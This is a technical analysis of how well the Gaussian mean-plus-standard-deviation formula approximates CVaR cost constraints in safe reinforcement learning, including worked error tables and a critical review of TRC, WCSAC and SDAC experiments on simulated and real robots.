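Keswani and colleagues describe cost distributions in safe reinforcement learning as heavy-tailed, and one of their theorems assumes a generalized Pareto-type tail. Their condition amounts to an index above 1, which allows infinite variance. The tasks studied here can't produce such tails because the cost return is bounded (by 100 at $\gamma=0.99$ if no step costs more than 1). The episode cost is also bounded when the episode has a time limit. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that Tetteh and Fleming evaluate, each type of violation adds a cost of 1 per step, and episodes last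 at most 1,000 steps.

Capping a cost makes its variance finite but does not make the normal formula reliable. For example, a Pareto cost with index 1.5 has infinite variance. If every value above 100 is replaced with 100, the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 5.4. At $\alpha=0.1$ the formula gives a CVaR of 12.3, close to the true value of 11.9. At $\alpha=0.01$ it gives 17.2, while the true value is 44.6. A good fit at one tail fraction is therefore poor evidence of a good fit at a smaller one.

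| Cost | Mean | Standard deviation | α = 0.1: formula | α = 0.1: true | α = 0.01: formula | α = 0.01: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.67 | 5.61 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 3.02 | 3.23 | 3.81 | 6.96 |
| Pareto, index 1.5, capped at 100 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 44.6 |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 30 | 62.7 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
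| 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 9.95 | 18.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Nine easy layouts to one hard | 5 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 15.8 |

The formula is too low in every row at $\alpha=0.01$, but at $\alpha=0.1$ it is too high in two of the six.

### When many small costs add up

The best argument for a normal cost return is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no single term dominates. Discounting complicates this argument because it gives the terms unequal weights. At $\gamma=0.99$, only the first few hundred costs contribute much to the sum, however long the episode lasts.

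Gerber (1971), in *The Discounted Central Limit Theorem and its Berry-Esseen Analogue*, proved a version for discounted sums. If the costs of successive steps are independent, have the same distribution and have three finite moments, the standardized discounted sum approaches a normal distribution as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Katriel (2018), in *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric*, shows that a finite variance is enough for convergence. Katriel also restates Gerber's bound on the error. The cumulative probabilities of the standardized sum and of a normal variable differ by at most

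$$5.4\,\frac{\mathbb{E}|c-\mathbb{E}c|^3}{\mathrm{sd}(c)^3}\,\sqrt{1-\gamma},$$

where $c$ is the cost of one step and $\mathrm{sd}(c)$ its standard deviation.

This bound is uninformative at commonly used discount factors. For the earlier example with a 1% chance of cost at each step, it equals 5.3 at $\gamma=0.99$, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. It drops below 1 only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9996. Even a tight bound of this kind would leave the CVaR uncertain, because it limits errors in probabilities but not in the size of the tail costs. Katriel's own bound, which uses a different measure of distance, becomes small when the cost of a single step is close to normal, but a cost that is zero 99% of the time is far from normal.

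Skewness gives a more useful estimate of the error. It is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation, and it is zero for a normal distribution. For independent steps with the same cost distribution, it equals

$$\text{skewness of the cost return}=\text{skewness of one step}\times\frac{(1-\gamma^2)^{3/2}}{1-\gamma^3}.$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the factor on the right is about $0.94\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. In the example, a single step has a skewness of 9.8, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the cost return still has a skewness of 0.93. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would reduce it to 0.29.

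Blanchet and Glynn (2018), in *Approximations for the Distribution of Perpetuities with Small Discount Rates*, correct the normal approximation for skewness. To first order, with $z$ the number of standard deviations above the mean and $\varsigma$ the skewness, they replace the normal probability $\Phi(z)$ with

$$\Phi(z)-\frac{\varsigma}{6}(z^2-1)\varphi(z).$$

Averaging over the tail turns this into a correction for CVaR:

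$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\mu+k\sigma\left(1+\frac{\varsigma\,q}{6}\right),\qquad q=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha).$$

Each unit of skewness adds about 0.37 standard deviations to the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, and 1.03 at $\alpha=0.01$. In the example, the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 2.46. The normal formula gives 2.24, which underestimates it by about 9%, and the corrected formula gives 2.48. At $\alpha=0.01$ the normal formula gives 2.88 and the true value is about 3.5, an underestimate of about 17%.

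A discount factor near 1 is not sufficient, because costs may be so rare that only a few fall within the period that discounting leaves visible. At $\gamma=0.99$, changing the chance of a cost has a large effect:

| Chance of a cost of 1 at each step | Mean cost return | Skewness | Normal formula at α = 0.1 | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.25 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.93 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
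| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.98 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 9.45 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

For small probabilities, the skewness is roughly 0.94 divided by the square root of the mean cost return. The cost return is therefore less normal for a policy with few violations than for one with many, even in this ideal case of independent steps. A policy of this type whose reported CVaR equals TRC's limit of 2.5 at $\alpha=0.125$ has a mean cost return of about 1.2 and a skewness of 0.84. In the last row of the table, costs are so rare that the cost return is usually zero, and the formula overstates the CVaR by about a third.

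### Costs that arrive together

Independence is unrealistic for a robot, because a robot inside a hazard zone at one step is usually still there at the next. However, *Berry–Esseen theorems under weak dependence* proves that, for undiscounted sums, the error can shrink at the best possible rate even when the terms are weakly dependent. *A Central Limit Theorem for Present Values of Discounted Cash Flows* proves a limit theorem for payments that arrive at random times, as the discount rate approaches zero. Blanchet and Glynn allow still more general processes, with random discounting as well as random payments, and recommend the approximation that TRC uses, a normal distribution with the exact mean and variance of the discounted sum.

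In their numerical example, payments and discount rates are both exponential, so the discounted sum has a gamma distribution, which is skewed and takes only positive values. With an average discount rate of 0.1 per period, the normal formula at $\alpha=0.1$ gives 16.8, which is 4% below the true CVaR of 17.5. With an average rate of 0.5, it gives 6.0, which is 10% below the true value of 6.7.

Dependence between nearby steps still slows the convergence, because a run of costs acts like one large cost. Suppose the robot enters a hazard with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, but each entry incurs a cost of 1 for ten consecutive steps. The mean cost return hardly changes (0.96 instead of 1), but the skewness rises from 0.93 to about 3. If we ignore the rare overlaps between runs, the normal formula at $\alpha=0.1$ gives 4.7, while the true CVaR is about 6.6. Grouping the costs into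 runs of ten roughly triples the relative error, from 9% to 29%.

When something that affects cost stays fixed for the whole episode, raising the discount factor $\gamma$ toward 1 no longer brings the distribution of total cost closer to normal. The convergence result of Blanchet and Glynn requires a single long-run average cost per step. In a navigation task with random layouts, the robot stays in the same layout until the episode ends, and a hard layout has a higher average cost than an easy one. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, random variation within each layout averages out, while the difference between layouts grows in proportion to the total cost. The rescaled distribution of total cost therefore approaches the distribution of the layouts' average costs.

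If there are nine easy layouts for every hard one, with average costs in the ratio 4 to 14, the cost has only two possible values in the limit where it doesn't vary within a layout. The normal formula at $\alpha=0.1$ then understates the CVaR by 27%, even if the cost return is almost perfectly normal within each layout.

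## What an optimizer does with a mean-and-variance constraint

The errors worked out so far apply to a fixed policy. During training, the optimizer looks for the policy with the most reward among those the formula accepts. Risky behaviour often increases reward, since a robot that cuts close to a hazard reaches its goal sooner. If the formula understates the risk of some high-reward policies, the optimizer will tend to choose one of them. The shape error for the chosen policy can then approach the largest possible value, even if it is small for most policies.

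The figures below again assume exact means and standard deviations.

### Policies that the constraint can't tell apart

At $\alpha=0.1$ the normal formula gives a CVaR of 62.7 for every policy whose cost has mean 10 and standard deviation 30. The earlier policy, with a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and zero in the rest, fits this description and has a true CVaR of 100. So does a policy with a cost of 308.5 in 1% of episodes and 7 in the rest, but its true CVaR is 37.1. Both policies satisfy a limit of 65 under the formula, so the optimizer chooses between them on reward alone. A limit of 65 on the true CVaR would rule out the first policy.

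Training could also move a policy from the safer case to the more dangerous one in small steps. If the share of high-cost episodes rises from 1% to 10% while the mean and standard deviation stay the same, the true CVaR rises from 37.1 to 100, passing 71.9 at a share of 5%. The formula gives 62.7 throughout. The constraint gradient combines only the gradients of the mean and the second moment, so it does not oppose a change that leaves both the same. A smaller trust region would slow this drift but not stop it.

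The drift can go no further, because 100 is the highest CVaR possible with this mean and standard deviation. Constraining only the mean and variance can also reduce reward, because a limit of 60 rejects both policies even though one has a CVaR well below 60.

No one seems to have reported a trust-region CVaR agent that drifted this way. WCSAC's failure in the bimodal SpyGame looks similar, but the shape error there probably had the opposite sign. Tang and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best policy in a toy problem where a car chooses between a slow lane and a fast lane with higher but more variable rewards. They ran every policy on a grid 1,000 times for each of a range of $\alpha$ values, and the best policy moved from the slow lane to the fast one as $\alpha$ rose. Rewards in both lanes were normal, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference in tails.

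### When a higher cost lowers the estimate

Suppose every episode costs 1. The standard deviation is zero and the formula gives 1. If the agent learns to avoid the cost in a tenth of episodes, the mean falls to 0.9, the standard deviation rises to 0.3 and the formula gives 1.43, although no episode has become more expensive. The true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is still 1. As the agent improves further, the formula's value peaks at 1.51 when a quarter of episodes are free of cost, then falls back to 1 when about three quarters are. Under a limit of 1.2, the original agent would therefore satisfy the constraint, but the agent that avoids the cost in a tenth of episodes would violate it.

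To find when this happens, let outcome $i$ have cost $x_i$ and probability $p_i$. Raising $x_i$ slightly raises the mean at the rate $p_i$ and the standard deviation at the rate $p_i(x_i-\mu)/\sigma$, so

$$\frac{\partial(\mu+k\sigma)}{\partial x_i}=p_i\left(1+k\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is negative when

$$x_i<\mu-\frac{\sigma}{k}.$$

Raising the cost of an outcome below this threshold lowers the estimated CVaR. The threshold lies 0.57 standard deviations below the mean at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.38 below at $\alpha=0.01$. In a normal distribution, 28% of episodes fall below the first threshold and 35% below the second. The incentive therefore exists even for a policy whose CVaR the formula gives exactly. Raising the costs of only the low-cost episodes makes the distribution less normal, but the formula uses only the mean and variance, so it cannot account for the change in shape.

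Since costs can't be negative, an episode can lie below the threshold only if $\sigma<k\mu$. The weight on the mean in the constraint gradient turns negative under the same condition. Policies with steady, frequent costs meet this condition, but those that rarely incur any cost usually don't.

For a less extreme example, let 70% of episodes cost 10 and 30% cost 20. The mean is 13, the standard deviation is 4.58 and the threshold is 10.4, just above the lower cost. The formula gives 21.04 at $\alpha=0.1$. Raising the lower cost from 10 to 11 reduces this to 20.94, while the true CVaR stays at 20. The formula's value keeps falling as the lower cost rises, reaching 20 when every episode costs 20. With a limit of 20.5, the original policy would therefore violate the constraint, while a policy that always incurs the maximum cost would satisfy it.

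An optimizer does better to reduce the cost of the high-cost episodes if it can. Cutting their cost by 1 lowers the formula's value by about 1.1, ten times as much as raising the cost of the low-cost episodes by 1. The perverse option of raising the low costs becomes attractive when the high costs are hard to reduce, or when extra cost in the low-cost episodes brings extra reward. A constraint on the true CVaR wouldn't discourage accepting extra cost for reward in those episodes either, because it ignores costs below the tail. But under the normal formula, this change also lowers the constrained value, which leaves room for higher costs in the tail. If the cost of the low-cost episodes rises to 15, the cost of the high-cost ones can rise to about 20.5 before the formula's value returns to 21.04.

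### Coherence, and older complaints about variance

In 1999 Artzner and colleagues proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. Doubling every cost should double the risk, and adding a fixed cost should increase the risk by exactly that amount. The risk of two combined costs should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Finally, a cost that is never lower than another should not count as less risky, a property called monotonicity. CVaR is coherent, but the normal formula is not, because it lacks only monotonicity among the four.

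In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) classify TRC and WCSAC as methods that penalize the standard deviation, which they note is not monotone.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that robots should use measures with all four properties and two more. They compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the second, even though it costs more under one disturbance and the same under the others. The normal formula uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, but it leads to the same choice. At $\alpha=0.1$ it gives 4.46 for the first controller and 4.21 for the second, although the true CVaR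 of both is 4.

The failure can also arise across time steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a decision maker who has been lucky early on may deliberately incur losses later to keep the variance small. One of their proofs contains a two-step example that carries over to costs. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to incur a further cost of 1. An agent that always declines has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the formula gives 1.38. An agent that accepts the extra cost only after a free first step always has a total cost of 1, and the formula gives 1. The second agent therefore scores better, even though its cost is never lower than the first agent's and is higher half the time.

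For this behaviour, the policy needs access to the costs already incurred. The robots in TRC's navigation tasks observe their goal, their motion and nearby hazards, but not past costs. A method that adds past costs to the state, as Canary does, would supply this information if the policy also receives the augmented state. Even without memory, a policy can often identify an easy layout from the small number of hazards detected, which is enough for it to raise costs selectively.

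Variance penalties are reasonable in some settings. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a process that deposits material on components, where the manufacturer wants the components to be alike. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) still maximizes the mean return minus a multiple of the return's variance. For safety costs, however, no one benefits when low-cost episodes become more like high-cost ones.

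### Do trained agents exploit it?

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P equals NP. A neural network trained in small updates will therefore often miss policies that need careful coordination between steps, including some of the perverse ones.

The clearest observed example comes from *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026), which computed optimal policies for an agent on a small grid. The reward is −1 for each step, +35 for reaching the goal and −35 for hitting an obstacle, and 8% of moves are random. At moderate risk aversion, the agent passed through a narrow gap between obstacles, arrived next to the goal and then made a couple of unnecessary moves before entering it. The objective penalizes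 each reward's deviation from a target for that time step. Random moves delay many episodes, so a large reward is more predictable at the sixth step than at the fourth, and the agent accepts the extra step penalties to reach the goal later.

When Cacciamani and colleagues trained a neural network on the same objective with a trust-region method, the pointless moves did not appear. They suggest that such solvers may smooth over odd optima that offer only a slight gain. Larger distortions still appear. In the same paper, a trust-region agent had to sell a block of shares under an older objective that penalized any unevenness of reward over time. It never sold them all at once, however risk-averse it was. Both objectives concern the variation of single rewards, so neither result directly tests the normal formula.

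Kim and Oh report no TRC policy that raised its low costs. Their final policies probably had little incentive to do so, because at their tail fraction the incentive disappears when the standard deviation exceeds 1.65 times the mean. The reported means and CVaRs of hazard entries imply ratios of about 2.3 to 4.3 across their four tasks. This evidence is only indirect, because training used a smooth cost instead of hazard entries. The CPO policies in the same experiments had more violations, and in three of the four tasks their ratio was close to 1. A TRC policy that is still unsafe early in training may well have a similar ratio.

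### Rare costs count by their squares

Suppose a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of a policy's episodes, picked at random, changes to cost $x$. To first order, the normal formula changes by $\varepsilon$ times

$$w(x)=(x-\mu)+\frac{k}{2\sigma}\left[(x-\mu)^2-\sigma^2\right],$$

and the true CVaR changes by $\varepsilon$ times

$$w_{\text{true}}(x)=\frac1\alpha\max(x-\nu,0)-(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\nu),$$

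where $\nu$ is the quantile at which the tail begins. A policy gradient multiplies an episode's weight by the gradient of its log probability, so these expressions determine how strongly each episode pushes on the policy.

The true weight is flat up to the tail and then rises in a straight line. The formula's weight is a parabola with its lowest point at $\mu-\sigma/k$, the threshold found earlier. For a normal cost at $\alpha=0.1$, with weights in units of one standard deviation, the two compare as follows:

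| Cost of the episode, in standard deviations from the mean | Weight in the normal formula | Weight in the true CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 26 | 37 |
| 10 | 97 | 87 |
| 20 | 370 | 187 |
| 50 | 2,243 | 487 |

Costs between about 1.6 and 8.6 standard deviations above the mean get too little weight, and more extreme ones get too much. Episodes with very low costs also raise the estimate, as if they were dangerous. At $\alpha=0.01$, the point above which costs get too much weight moves out to about 72 standard deviations, so excessive weight on rare events is mainly a problem at large tail fractions.

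If a policy's costs are normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and one episode in 10,000 is changed to cost 1,000, the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ rises from 13.5 to 14.5, while the formula's value doubles to 27.8. Under a limit of 20, the agent would have to make the event about 70% rarer to bring the formula's value within the limit. A designer may welcome that if the event is a crash, but a limit of 20 on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes doesn't require it, since that average is already 14.5.

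Small batches mostly hide this effect. A batch of 20 episodes almost never contains the event, and the formula then gives about 13.5. If the event occurs once, it makes up 5% of the batch and the formula gives about 438, while averaging the two worst episodes gives even more, about 507. Overcaution can build up only in a critic that averages over many batches, and the square-root loss in TRC and WCSAC counteracts it by shrinking the learned variance.

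No experiment isolates the effect of the squares, although some agents trained with the normal formula did become too cautious. In the merging task of Tang and colleagues, agents with $\alpha$ at or below 0.1 succeeded in every test under the traffic they had trained on. When the other cars were faster or more numerous, these agents merged in only 1% to 11% of trials and almost never collided. At $\alpha=1$, where the variance has no influence, the success rate was 76% to 92%, with collisions in 8% to 18% of trials. Poor estimates from the critic could explain this result equally well, because the traffic was unlike anything in training. On left turns under similar changes, the agents with low $\alpha$ succeeded every time.

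It is also unclear whether the Gaussian approximation made WCSAC overcautious on the wheeled robot. WCSAC had no violations there but earned a negative reward, which Kim and Oh attribute to its Lagrange multiplier growing quickly after violations early in training.

In other experiments, agents were not cautious enough. Luo and colleagues trained agents to maximize reward minus a multiple of some measure of its spread. In a maze with a short path through a cell of random reward and a longer, predictable path, penalizing the standard deviation worked well when the random reward was normal or nearly so, and less well when it was uniform or Pareto. In a simulated moon landing, landing on the right half of the ground added normal noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward. Agents landed on the left less than 60% of the time with a standard-deviation penalty and more than 80% of the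 time with a penalty based on sampled CVaR. Because the added noise was normal, a badly fitting tail probably doesn't explain the difference. Noisy gradients are a more plausible cause, since the standard deviation's gradients were relatively noisy early in training in the maze.

Penalizing squared rewards can stop an agent from learning a task. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, used a similar maze to test a method that penalizes the variance of individual rewards. They found that this kind of penalty kept agents away from the goal. With a goal reward of 20 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the squared term alone subtracts 40 from the reward for reaching it. TRC avoids this problem because it computes variance only for costs.

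## What the published TRC experiments establish

Kim and Oh trained policies under the normal formula and calculated the CVaR of the results with the same formula, so their experiments don't test the normal assumption. An experiment could test it by measuring the worst episodes of such a policy directly.

### Four robots and five rival methods

Three of Kim and Oh's four tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In these tasks, a robot has to reach a goal without passing through hazard areas. Each episode starts with eight hazards and one goal at random positions, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the current one. The robots are a simple "point", a car and the four-legged "doggo". Because doggo was hard to train directly, they first trained a controller that walks it to a given spot in an empty arena, so the safe agent only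 has to choose the spot.

The fourth task uses Jackal, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath. Kim and Oh trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a real Jackal among obstacles without further training. They did not allow the robot to reverse because its laser scanner covers only 270 degrees.

TRC used a tail fraction of 0.125 and a cost limit of 0.025 per step. Kim and Oh trained every method with five random seeds per task. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian limit the mean cost, WCSAC limits CVaR using the Gaussian formula, and PG-CVaR and CPPO limit a CVaR estimated from samples. Kim and Oh tried limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian and reported the best result.

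| Method | What it limits | Lagrange multiplier | Score (point, car, doggo) | Mean violations per step (point, car, doggo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | CVaR, normal formula | no | 12.9, 15.6, 11.1 | 0.003, 0.002, 0.004 |
| CPO | mean | no | 8.3, 12.9, 6.0 | 0.020, 0.011, 0.021 |
| WCSAC | CVaR, normal formula | yes | −0.2, 5.6, 10.5 | 0.016, 0.003, 0.001 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | mean | yes | 6.1, 4.2, none given | 0.022, 0.023, none given |
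| PG-CVaR | CVaR, sampled | yes | 0.0, −0.4, none given | 0.026, 0.024, none given |
| CPPO | CVaR, sampled | yes | −1.7, −1.2, none given | 0.019, 0.006, none given |

TRC has the highest score on every task. Kim and Oh report that its score is on average 1.93 times that of the second-best method across the four tasks. Most of that average comes from the real Jackal, where TRC's reward was 3.91 times CPO's. On the three simulated tasks the ratios are 1.55, 1.21 and 1.06.

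The score is an episode's total reward divided by one plus its number of violations, so it barely reflects how bad the worst episodes are. Suppose two policies earn a reward of 20 in every episode and violate the constraint in one episode out of ten. In those episodes, the first policy commits 50 violations and the second commits 500. Their average scores are 18.04 and 18.00.

On the real robot, Kim and Oh ran each of three methods for ten episodes:

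| Method | Reward | Mean violations per step | Reported CVaR | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 0.276 | 0.704 | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 of 10 |

Ten episodes are too few to rule out collisions in the worst eighth of cases, the tail that TRC is supposed to control. A robot with a one-in-eight chance of colliding in each episode would complete ten without a collision 26% of the time.

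### Are two moments steadier than a sampled CVaR?

The violation rates of PG-CVaR and CPPO, the two methods that sample the tail, fluctuated strongly during training, and their scores did not rise. Kim and Oh therefore suspect that sampling the tail makes training unstable.

The scores fit an explanation based on Lagrange multipliers at least as well as one based on the Gaussian approximation. On the point and car tasks, the two methods without multipliers beat all four methods with them, regardless of which quantity each method limits. TRPO-Lagrangian doesn't estimate a CVaR, but its violation rates also fluctuated, which Kim and Oh attribute to the multiplier. WCSAC uses the Gaussian formula, but it did no better than PG-CVaR on the point task. It scored higher than both sampling methods on the car task, but it also uses a different underlying learning algorithm.

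Later accounts from the TRC group differ on what makes training unstable. Kim and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the auxiliary variable used to estimate CVaR can destabilize training. This variable is the $\nu$ in the minimization formula for CVaR, which the agent has to learn along with the policy. Oh attributes the instability of Lagrangian methods in general to oscillating multipliers. Separating these causes would require running a trust-region method with a sampled CVaR, which neither TRC paper does.

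### The reported CVaR comes from the normal formula

Kim and Oh concluded that TRC satisfied its constraints because the normal formula, applied to the violation counts, gave values below 0.025. This shows that the counts had a small mean and standard deviation. It can't show whether the formula gives the right CVaR, because any error from assuming a normal distribution affects both the constraint and the measurement. Averaging the worst eighth of the recorded episodes would have avoided this problem.

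Some of the published values can't be true CVaRs. The CVaR of a nonnegative count is at most $\mu/\alpha$, which here is eight times the mean. On the car task, WCSAC has a reported mean of 0.003 and a reported CVaR of 0.067. Even if the mean was 0.0035 before rounding, the true CVaR could not exceed 0.028. On the point task, WCSAC's reported CVaR is 0.167, but the highest possible value is 0.132. Averaging over seeds doesn't explain this, because the same cap applies to the averages. The Gaussian formula therefore overestimated the CVaR in both cases, which made WCSAC look worse than it was.

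TRC's values are not impossible, but a normal distribution describes them badly. On the point task, the implied standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{0.017-0.003}{1.647}=0.0085,$$

nearly three times the mean. A normal distribution with these moments would have 36% of episodes below zero violations.

### What the figures guarantee without the normal assumption

Kim and Oh did not publish the individual counts, but the mean and the implied standard deviation limit how high the true CVaR can be. At $\alpha=0.125$, the distribution-free bounds derived earlier cap it at the smaller of $\mu+2.646\,\sigma$ and $8\mu$. The last three columns below are calculated from rounded figures, which are averages over seeds in the simulated tasks. The ranges in the last column allow for rounding.

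| Task | Reported mean | Reported CVaR | Implied standard deviation | Share of a normal distribution below zero | Highest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.0085 | 36% | 0.020 to 0.026 |
| Car | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.0085 | 41% | 0.012 to 0.020 |
| Doggo | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.0091 | 33% | 0.027 to 0.029 |
| Real Jackal | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.0121 | 37% | 0.028 to 0.036 |

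The car policy meets the limit of 0.025 on average over the seeds, whatever the shape of its cost distribution, but a single seed could still exceed the limit. For the point task, the published figures are rounded too coarsely to show whether the highest possible CVaR is above or below the limit. For doggo and the real Jackal, the true CVaR could be above the limit however the figures were rounded.

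These are worst cases, and the true values may be much lower. On the point task, the CVaR could be as low as 0.0035 if a few extremely bad episodes account for most of the variance. More plausibly, most episodes have no violations and the number in the rest is exponentially distributed. With the reported moments, the CVaR would then be about 0.021 for the point robot, 0.016 for the car, 0.024 for doggo and 0.030 for the real Jackal. The normal formula would be right for the car and about a fifth too low for the other three, but only the Jackal would exceed the limit.

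### One bad run on the real robot

The reported Jackal figures, which cover only ten episodes, imply that the standard deviation of TRC's violation rate is about 3.0 times its mean. For ten nonnegative numbers, this ratio is largest when nine of them are zero, and it is then 3 (or 3.16 if the variance is computed by dividing by nine instead of ten). Nearly all of TRC's violations must therefore have occurred in a single episode, in which the violation rate was about 0.04 per step.

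The worst eighth of ten episodes consists of the worst episode and a quarter of the next worst. Its average is at least 0.030 for any values that round to the published ones, and about 0.032 if the other nine episodes had no violations. The CVaR of these ten episodes was therefore above the limit of 0.025, although the Gaussian formula gave 0.024.

Another ten runs might have included no bad episodes, or two, so these runs don't establish that the policy's long-run CVaR is too high. But the claim that TRC satisfied its tail constraint on the real robot depends entirely on the Gaussian formula for CVaR.

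### Collisions that dwarf the limit

Jackal's collision cost equals the number of steps remaining, which by design splits the episodes into two clusters. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, $\gamma=0.99$, and the robot collides at step 100, the added cost of 900 contributes about 329 to the cost return, against a limit of 2.5.

If such collisions were the only cost, the true CVaR would stay within the limit as long as they happened in fewer than about one episode in 1,050. The Gaussian formula would require fewer than one in 47,000. Near the limit, the formula is therefore much stricter about early collisions than a correct CVaR constraint, which may have helped TRC avoid them. No critic could accurately estimate frequencies this low from a few thousand episodes, but a single simulated collision would greatly raise the estimated second moment and push the policy away from obstacles.

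CPO was trained on the same collision cost and collided in four of its ten real runs. Its constraint weights a collision by its cost, not by the square of that cost, so the comparison is consistent with a benefit from the second moment. It is also consistent with chance, because if both policies were equally safe, all four collisions would fall within either policy's ten runs about 9% of the time.

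### Did limiting the variance make a difference?

The published figures suggest that TRC's lower violation rates come from a stricter limit on overall cost rather than from its focus on the tail. Compared with CPO, TRC reduced the mean violation rate by more than 80% on each simulated task, but reduced the implied standard deviation by only 53% to 63%.

This is roughly what would happen if TRC made violations rarer without making them any less severe. Imagine that violations come in separate bursts, for example when a robot cuts through a hazard. If bursts become rarer but stay the same size, the mean and the variance fall by the same factor, so the variance divided by the mean does not change. For violations per 1,000 steps, this ratio barely differs between the two methods:

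| Task | CPO: variance divided by mean | TRC: variance divided by mean |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 27 | 24 |
| Car | 30 | 36 |
| Doggo | 22 | 21 |

Rounding alone could produce the differences. A tail constraint can work by making bursts rarer, which may be the only way to make a navigating robot safer, but a tighter limit on the mean might have done the same.

By the $8\mu$ bound, a mean below $\alpha d=0.125\times0.025=0.0031$ guarantees a CVaR below 0.025 for any distribution. The obvious baseline for TRC is therefore CPO with a limit of 0.0031, which needs neither a second moment nor a normal assumption. The strictest limit Kim and Oh tried for CPO was 0.005, which guarantees a CVaR of at most 0.04. On the point task, they compared TRC with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at several limits by plotting final reward against total violations during training. TRC had the best combination of high reward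 and few violations. This is some evidence that TRC does more than tighten the mean limit, although its advantage over CPO at 0.005 could also come from the difference in strictness.

The counted violations are not the costs on which the agents trained, either. In the Safety Gym tasks, the training cost rises smoothly as the robot approaches a hazard. Kim and colleagues, who use the same goal task, give the formula as

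$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.2-x)}},$$

where $x$ is the distance to the nearest hazard, apparently measured from its centre. A robot that stays 0.57 from the centre, almost three times the hazard's radius of 0.2, incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step without a single violation.

The smooth cost is rarely close to zero for a whole episode, so its episode total may be closer to normally distributed than the violation count is. If so, the normal formula might fit the constrained quantity better than the published counts suggest. Anyone with the code could check this by recording the discounted training cost of each evaluation episode.

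### Off-policy TRC measures violations, not tails

Kim and Oh evaluated the off-policy version on simulated robots in MuJoCo and Safety Gym and again on Jackal. They kept the first paper's constraint but dropped its circular measurement, and they report no CVaR. Their safety results are violation rates, total violations during training and the number of failures. Oh summarizes the experiments with the total number of violations and a score that divides reward by violations.

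The totals are a good measure of how much harm an agent causes while it learns, which reusing old data is meant to reduce. They give no information about the tail, because a thousand violations in one episode produce the same total as one violation in each of a thousand episodes. Failure counts are more informative, since a collision is one of the worst outcomes, but they measure how often that outcome occurs, not the average cost of the worst eighth of episodes.

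### A rerun that kept the formula and changed the critics

Kim and colleagues later used off-policy TRC as a baseline for their method, SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic). They trained point and car robots on the goal task and on a task that required pressing the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. They ran each method with five seeds and used $\alpha=0.25$ for the risk-averse versions.

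Like TRC, SDAC applies the normal formula to the whole cost return, but it computes the return's mean and second moment from quantiles that its critics predict. At $\alpha=0.25$, SDAC satisfied the constraint on all four tasks, with 1.78 times fewer violations on average than the second-best algorithm. Off-policy TRC was less safe than SDAC in most cases, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its lack of distributional critics.

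Both methods use the same formula, so a difference in moment error is a more likely explanation than a difference in shape error. A further test supports this. When Kim and colleagues trained SDAC's critics on longer stretches of recorded experience, which reduces bias, the number of violations on the point goal task fell. The reward also fell, because the targets became noisier. However, the comparison with off-policy TRC does not isolate the effect of the critics, because SDAC also rewards random exploration and computes its surrogates differently.

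WCSAC's average cost hardly changed between $\alpha=0.25$ and $\alpha=1$, even though the variance has no influence at $\alpha=1$. Kim and colleagues explain that this is because WCSAC limits an average of the CVaRs at individual states, not the CVaR of the whole cost return. Their explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which averaging over easy and hard layouts hid most of the tail.

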